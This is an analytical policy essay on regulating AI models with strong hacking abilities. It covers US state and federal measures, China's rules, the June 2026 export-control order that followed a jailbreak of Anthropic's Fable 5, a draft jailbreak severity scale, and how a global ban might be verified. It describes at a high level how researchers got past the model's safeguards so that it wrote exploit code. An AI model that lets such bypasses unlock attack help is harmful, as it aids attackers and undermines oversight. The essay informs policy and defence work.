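The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with SB 53's wording, according to *We're in the dumbest timeline*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a framework that Global Relay's *Illinois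 imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls the strongest of its kind in the country.

State fines are much smaller than the EU's. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion earns in about ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company $1.5 billion. The state laws probably have more effect by requiring companies to publish their safety promises, since breaking a published promise is embarrassing as well as illegal.

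### China

Under China's criminal law, supplying a program made specially for breaking into or taking control of computers carries up to three years in prison, or up to seven in especially serious cases. The law also covers supplying an ordinary program while knowing that the recipient will use it for such a crime. A general-purpose model is hard to fit into either category, as it is under the Budapest Convention.

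China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms with the authorities. The measures focus much more on the content a model produces for the public than on its ability to break into a network. Officials can order a company to correct a problem or suspend its service.

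A separate rule from 2021 requires companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to the government within two days and bans publishing programs made specifically to exploit such flaws. Practice may be stricter than these texts require. In July, *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described both the United States and China as tightening control over the most advanced models.

### Whether a release in the United States needs approval

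No American law requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. In practice, though, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic needed the government's agreement to release their strongest models, and the arrangement appears to have continued.

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead announced a limited preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Hours later, Anthropic announced that it had the administration's approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The GPT-5.6 preview went to about 20 vetted partners and lasted until the Commerce Department cleared a wide release on about 8 July (Stan, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, 2026).

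A White House official disputed this description, telling CNBC that the administration does not provide approvals. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also cites two people who said the government had begun to decide which organisations get early access. Altman's statement is stronger evidence than the official's denial, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to launch and changed its plans anyway.

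Companies also had reason to fear refusing. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's two best models off the market. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this made the government's later requests voluntary "in name only". The Center is a left-leaning think tank that criticizes the president, but the sequence of events supports its argument. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described approval before release as the administration's current approach.

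It is less clear how far the practice extends. The known cases involve two companies and models with unusually strong hacking skills. Nobody has shown that a small developer, or one that publishes a weaker open model, has to ask before release. The practice affects only the release of models, not building them or using them internally.

### The order of 2 June and the August framework

Formally, the government's role is much smaller. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose to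 help the government select those partners.

The order explicitly states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for developing or releasing a model. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the president added that clause after pulling an earlier draft over concerns about competition with China, hours before a signing ceremony in May. The earlier draft also made the review voluntary but allowed 90 days for it. Writing about the June order, the journal also argues that a mandatory system would need a law from Congress or some existing statutory power, and that the courts would otherwise block it. The June export controls rested on a separate law.

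The order's only instruction about punishment is for the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. The order creates no new offence.

The order defines the models it covers by what they can do, while the European and Californian laws use the amount of computation used to train them. Capability is a better test of hacking risk, because a small specialised model can be more dangerous than a large general one. But the tests are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

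*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. They discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House that week but did not publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). In September, a group of advocates asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know which models it covered. A smaller company that wants to comply may therefore not know what the government expects of it.

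### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September the president signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), and the administration announced an accord with AI companies. The vice president presented this cooperation as preferable to regulation, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force, began work in October and told companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

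In early December the SI Force and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed on dates for safety measures, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold an independent board committee meeting to review compliance.

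The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It also sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract. Even so, an audit of how a company isolates and monitors its tests would address the July failures more directly than a review just before release.

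### Bills before Congress

Three bills, which Hashim and colleagues compare in *Transformer*, would give the government explicit legal power to block models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues regard the bill as putting the administration's current practice into law. A statute would at least make the requirement public.

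The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, including for internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a model's capabilities grow or what goes into developing it.

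Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent evaluators, as MONITOR does, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan wrote the original with a Republican, Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version. In July, Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the original bill could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing such models.

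In September, Senator John Kennedy prepared a bill for an AI "kill switch", or emergency shutdown, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a switch could stop a closed model, but not copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the only one of these bills that would forbid development outright. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. A model can be very good at hacking without being superintelligent, so whether the permanent ban would cover it depends on those traits. The pause would affect such models sooner, along with all other advanced models.

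| Instrument | What it restricts | At what point | Penalty or sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (US) | Breaking into or damaging computers | Use | Prison, up to ten years for many offences |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Making or supplying tools meant mainly for computer crime | Before or during use | Set by each country; up to two years in Britain |
| UN cybercrime convention, Article 11 | The same | The same | Set by each country |
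| EU AI Act | Failing to assess, reduce or report systemic risks | Mainly once the model is on the market | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model |
| SB 53 (California) | Failing to publish and follow a safety plan or report incidents | Release and use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Release and use | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
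| Criminal law (China) | Supplying tools made specially for intrusion | Supply | Up to seven years in prison |
| Interim Measures (China) | Offering certain public AI services without assessment | Public launch | Orders to correct or suspend the service |
| Order of 2 June and August framework (US) | Nothing, on paper | Before release | None |
| SI Force accord (US) | Nothing binding | Development and release | None |
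| MONITOR Act (bill) | Releasing an advanced model without approval | Release | Refusal of approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Deploying unsafe models; growth in capabilities | Development, internal use and release | Orders to halt; liability for damage |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Models that the regulator finds dangerous | After evaluation | Power to block the model |
| Kennedy's bill | Continued operation in an emergency | Use | Shutdown |
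| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Building superintelligence or its precursors | Development | Criminal, according to Reason |

The SAFE AI Act fits the July 2026 incidents best, because it would cover models that a company uses only internally. The liability rule would also have given Hugging Face a direct claim for the cost of rebuilding its machines. None of the three bills would have done much about the autumn's attacks, in which criminals used cheap open models already in circulation.

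The SAFE AI Act's main weakness, as Hashim and colleagues point out, is that most of it would not apply for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. If models' time horizon on hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 14-fold before the main rules took effect.

### The prospects for a binding law

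House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators said in September that their chamber's proposals were not moving either (Stanciuc). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced.

Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should help MONITOR and FRONTIER. Their sponsors would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and the president has so far preferred voluntary agreements. The SAFE AI Act already has one Republican sponsor. The administration's conduct may also weaken the argument against legislation, because companies that already wait for permission have less to lose from a law that sets out how to get it.

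A licensing law would also face a constitutional challenge. American courts are very suspicious of rules that make people get the government's permission before they publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to uphold a ban, and bear the burden of proof there.

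These protections matter most for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights. Requiring a licence to sell access to a closed model looks more like ordinary regulation of a service. Congress could therefore find it legally easier to restrict closed models, which developers can already monitor and withdraw, than open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

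## What happened when export controls were applied to hacking tools and models

Governments can use export controls to restrict software without passing a new licensing law. These controls require companies to get permission before they send certain goods or knowledge to foreigners. The United States applied them to encryption until 2000. In 2013, 41 countries agreed to apply them to some hacking tools, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied them to two of Anthropic's models.

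### Encryption in the 1990s

American law treated strong encryption as a munition. The government argued that exporting it freely would let adversaries communicate in secret. From 1992, software companies could easily export products with keys of up to 40 bits, but products with longer keys usually needed a licence that was hard to get.

Key length is easy to measure, so companies could tell whether a product met the export limit. But a 40-bit key has only about a trillion possible values. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez used idle computers to break a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days.

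The export controls on encryption mainly hindered American software companies, which had to maintain a version with weak encryption for foreigners, and the customers who relied on that version. They did little to stop people who wanted strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann's email encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which the rules allowed them to export, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

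The government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute their failure to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak export-grade keys, and that attackers could make them use those keys.

### "Intrusion software" from 2013

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods to control, and each country enforces the list under its own law. In December 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software". European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents, and the members wanted the power to stop such sales.

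The members defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that also either takes or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. They controlled the products used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

Security researchers objected that the definition described their daily work. To prove that a flaw is serious, a researcher often has to defeat a protection and run outside code. Explaining the method to a foreign software maker could count as exporting controlled knowledge, even if the flaw was in that company's own product. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015, it received almost 300 comments, many of them highly critical. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. That autumn,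 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal complications.

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and the United States reopened negotiations with the other members. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who had criticized the original text, advised the American delegation. In December 2017, the members exempted knowledge that people share to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. They also narrowed the rule on software to tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software and excluded ordinary updates. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

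It is hard to tell how much the controls reduced the spyware trade. They let governments refuse licences but did not require them to. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad licence and revoked it only in 2016, after hackers published the company's internal files. The controls did have some force against companies that prosecutors could reach. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of another spyware maker, FinFisher, with selling to Turkey without a licence.

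### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Anthropic writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AISI and others spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them had found a *universal jailbreak*, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

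On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, told government officials that its researchers had bypassed the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 pm, according to a source at the company, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe.

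In a formal letter that arrived at 5:21 pm, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

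Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm, roughly a day after Amazon's call. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### What Amazon had found

According to Anthropic, prompts from Amazon's researchers led Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its first statement, Anthropic had described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and had not mentioned the exploit code.

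Anthropic argued that the method gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, the weaker models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. Kimi is a Chinese model, so an American order against Anthropic did not stop foreign users from using Kimi.

Anthropic made this comparison itself, but two security specialists supported its main point. Moussouris, who had been shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had spoken with technical staff involved and thought that other companies' models had the same issue. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) also reports that Amazon was mainly concerned about "proofs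 of concept", code that security teams often use to understand and fix a flaw.

The government's side described the jailbreak as much more serious. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both positions. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

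The government and Anthropic were partly judging different things. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because none surpassed the level of Mythos. The official was talking about everything the underlying model can do, while Anthropic was describing only what Amazon's method had unlocked. The government could reasonably worry that filters which missed a minor request might also miss a dangerous one. Anthropic intends Fable to block requests to write exploits, so the filters failed at least once. But no published evidence shows that Amazon's method unlocked anything more dangerous than the exploit demonstration.

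The government may also have had reasons it did not give. Tech Policy Press mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities. That fear would explain a ban on foreigners better than Amazon's findings do, but the report relies on a single source.

Other observers suspected retaliation. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them from being used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks it reasonable to suspect that personal animosity played a part. A security researcher quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, put some of the blame on Anthropic, saying that the company had talked about its product as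 if it were a munition until a government believed it.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Lutnick had issued the order through an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before used export controls to restrict access to a running AI model.

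Export law fits a model's weights best, since a foreigner who gets them has the technology itself, but Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border, rather than possession of a technology.

Under the export rules, an American company can also "export" controlled technology without sending it abroad, by releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt counts as a release, because the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not. The department could reply that a user might train a copy of the model on its answers, but the rules don't treat giving a foreigner there a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though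 a skilled person can, with much effort, work out the source code from it.

The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, but notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators doubted existing law covered it.

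Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the company with much less to contest.

### The effects on defenders and allies

The order cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, according to people quoted in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), although the agency may have kept earlier versions.

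About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. They argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They are right that cutting off Mythos 5's vetted users took nothing from criminals who never had permission to use it. But they did not quantify the harm, and defenders could still use the weaker models that Anthropic considered good enough to repeat Amazon's findings.

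Allied governments and businesses lost access without warning, and some companies had to stop mid-task. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned against building on models that another country might switch off overnight. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch".

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe, an American ally, build its own satellite system, Galileo. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that European and Asian customers are already looking for more dependable suppliers of AI, and that Chinese open-weight models benefit because no government can suddenly withdraw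 them. This is plausible, but an 18-day interruption is too short to show whether many customers will switch. Investors seem to have stopped worrying about the interruption by the time of Anthropic's stock offering in November.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it again. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained blocked, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it.

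The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan reports that the conditions required Anthropic to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

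Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has relayed this accurately, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the order arrived. But this brief summary comes from the company whose safeguards were tested, and it doesn't describe what CAISI tried.

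Along with a repaired filter, the government got Anthropic's promise of earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, computing power for government research, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and advance copies of the company's reports on attackers. Four weeks earlier, the order of 2 June had only invited companies to share models before release.

Rasser argues that the government needs remedies between doing nothing and shutting a model down. Officials could require a fix and extra monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and reserve emergency orders for acute threats. Rasser also proposes a 72-hour emergency review in which a new agency would check the specific claim. That seems feasible for a report like Amazon's if the agency has already tested the model and has enough staff (CAISI has about 30).

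### A scale for jailbreaks

Riegler and colleagues see the June dispute as a disagreement about measurement, because the two sides had no agreed way to say how much the bypass added to what other models could already do. Shortly after the government lifted the controls, Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. It has four criteria:

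- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Evaluators score each criterion and add the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level if they think the danger is greater than the scale indicates, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall, however easy it is to find or use.

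Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in a component used by a huge number of programs. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have scored above zero, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool could find it then. If the same jailbreak led a model to find Log4Shell today, the model would be doing exactly the same thing, but the jailbreak would score zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

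Under this rule, Amazon's bypass would score zero if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The two sides could have checked that comparison on 12 June by giving the same code to GPT-5.5. With a shared scale, they would have known which test to run, even if they still disagreed about the answer.

The comparison can still mislead if a weaker model matches the result only with a much better scaffold or a lot of expert help. According to Riegler and colleagues, the draft therefore requires an equivalent scaffold, a reasonable timescale and no additional expert input. It also matters who runs the test, because the developer has an obvious interest in a low score.

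A score of zero also doesn't mean that an attack would be harmless. Log4Shell, for example, can still do damage on a computer that nobody has updated. The scale measures only marginal risk, as does Anthropic's rule for which searches for flaws Fable 5 may help with. It doesn't determine the level at which a government should take a model off the market.

### Definition, speed and enforcement

Each control defined its target differently. The encryption rule set a numerical limit, which was clear but left customers with protection that grew weaker as computers improved. The Wassenaar members defined tools by what they do, but their definition also covered legitimate research. In June the Commerce Department named two products, which made the order's scope clear but left other developers unable to tell what would make their own models a target. An official told Axios that anything at Mythos's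 level or above would have to go through the administration, but the government had published no test for that level.

The Wassenaar members took four years to fix their definition. At the rate AISI estimated in February, models' time horizons on hacking tasks would double about ten times in that period. A technical definition of a dangerous model could easily be out of date before countries agreed on it. The June order avoided this problem by taking effect within hours, but the government acted before settling the factual question the order depended on.

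The June order was also by far the easiest to enforce, because both models were closed and Anthropic could withdraw them completely in an evening. PGP could not be withdrawn this way because users had their own copies, and the same is true of open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that American export controls will not keep frontier AI from spreading. The order doesn't refute their argument, because it removed only one company's products, and other companies' models could still do comparable tasks.

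All three controls placed much of their burden on people trying to obey the law, partly because a licence rule mostly affects those who would apply for a licence. Better drafting can reduce this burden, as the 2017 exemptions did, but only if the drafters know which legitimate work the rule would disrupt.

Three cases cannot prove that such controls never work. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how many messages the agencies read because of weak export keys, or how many spyware sales a licence requirement prevented. A control that fails to stop a technology from spreading may still delay the spread long enough to be useful. These cases are also well known partly because they went badly, and a licence refusal that kept a tool from a hostile government would attract much less attention.

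These cases are even weaker evidence about a ban on development. American companies could always build strong encryption for domestic customers, and Anthropic could keep working on Mythos throughout June, although without the foreign employees who needed access to it. A ban on training would apply before there was a finished model to copy, so how easily PGP crossed borders is weak evidence about whether such a ban would hold.

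## Whether a prohibition could hold in every country

The US government could force two models off the market in an evening because Anthropic is an American company, but it had no such power over Moonshot AI in Beijing. A worldwide ban on building models that are good at hacking would therefore need an agreement between governments. They would have to define what they were banning, bring in every state able to train such a model, detect breaches, and punish them severely enough to deter others.

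### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

No agreement can recall models that people have already downloaded, so a ban could at best stop attackers from getting better ones. AISI has estimated how good the downloaded models are by matching each one to closed models with similar scores and counting the months between their releases.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

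AISI considers the longer figure weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability. If the leader's time horizon doubles every $d$ months and the follower is $L$ months behind on the same path, the follower's horizon is this fraction of the leader's:

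$$2^{-L/d}$$

With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a follower four months behind has about 55 percent of the leader's horizon, and one seven months behind has about 36 percent. At the lags of 2025, the follower would have had between 23 and 41 percent. If the doubling time is about three months, which AISI's tests with larger budgets make plausible, today's lag of four to seven months gives the follower only 20 to 40 percent.

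### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026. A week later, before the company's deadline for publishing the weights, the British and American testing bodies released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American average on ExploitBench.

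| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks taken to full code execution | not reported | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones | not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Full code execution, the most serious result an exploit can achieve, lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 succeeded in none of the 41 tasks, so its true success rate on tasks like these is probably below 7 percent.

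On the simulated network, K3 was closer to the leading models. It averaged 17 steps, about what Opus 4.6 managed in February, which suggests a lag of about five months. K3 completed the whole network only once, which could be luck, but it shows that an open model can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has got it inside. Before K3, only four publicly released models had done so, all of them closed.

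AISI tested the closed models without their safeguards, as in its other hacking tests. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses.

Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. The test of Kimi K3 appears to be the latest government test of an open model's hacking ability, and the leading models have improved since. For example, GPT-6 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest range by December.

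If the lag of four to seven months had held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview's April level between August and November. K3 had not reached that level in July, and no published test shows that a later open model has. AISI warns that the lag may change, and that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

### Agreeing on what to ban

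Governments could define forbidden models by the amount of computation used to train them or by what they can do. Inspectors can estimate computation from the number of chips and how long they ran, but computation is a poor predictor of hacking ability.

A limit on ability would fit the purpose better, and the K3 assessment shows that governments can test a model within a week. But they need a finished model to test, so a developer might learn that a model was illegal only after building it. Governments would also have to agree on the scaffold and token budget, since both can change the result. The bigger difficulty is that models seem to gain much of their hacking skill by learning to program. A strict limit could ban the best programming models, which neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown any wish to give up.

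The U.S. and Chinese governments use different names for the technology. The White House said in September that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese State Council's version of the agreement calls it "AI" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference may be little more than branding, but it is a poor sign for a treaty that would depend on exact technical terms.

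### Two countries with most of the computing power

The main reason to think a ban could hold is that very few countries could break it on their own. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, showing that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. The 50 top-ranked models all come from those two countries. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover nearly all the important developers.

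The facilities are also hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, as much as a small city. The most advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, especially the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print them. If these suppliers' governments cooperated, they could track most new chips and refuse to supply a country that stayed outside the agreement.

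This advantage would shrink over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research from 2024 which found that better training methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over three years, the requirement would fall by a factor of

$$2^{36/8} \approx 23$$

A model that needs a 150-megawatt cluster to train today would then need only about 7 megawatts to train in the same time, even if chips did not improve. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, already draws about 5 megawatts. Inspectors would have to watch many more sites each year just to prevent people from training the same models.

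The decline might be slower under a ban, because the leading companies develop many of the better methods while training the models that a ban would forbid. The research also measured language models in general, and hacking ability may not follow the same trend. Even so, the concentration of computing power seems more likely to make a ban workable for some years than indefinitely.

### Checking that nobody is cheating

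In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify limits on large training runs. Each AI chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory, and developers would keep records of how they had trained each model. Inspectors would check that the fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched the declared training runs. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect a large secret stock.

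Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. Suppose that a forbidden training run used 1 percent of a country's registered chips and left a trace on each of them. If inspectors picked 300 chips at random, the chance that at least one came from the forbidden run would be

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The calculation covers only registered chips, and an intelligence agency is the kind of organisation that might keep some off the register. The scheme also detects large training runs, not hacking ability. Someone could use far fewer chips to train an open-weight model further on exploits, and inspectors might never notice.

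*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with a similar problem in arms control, the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to check for secret underground tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That summer they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Underground testing stayed legal and continued for decades. A similar compromise on AI might ban the largest training runs, which are visible from outside, and allow smaller ones.

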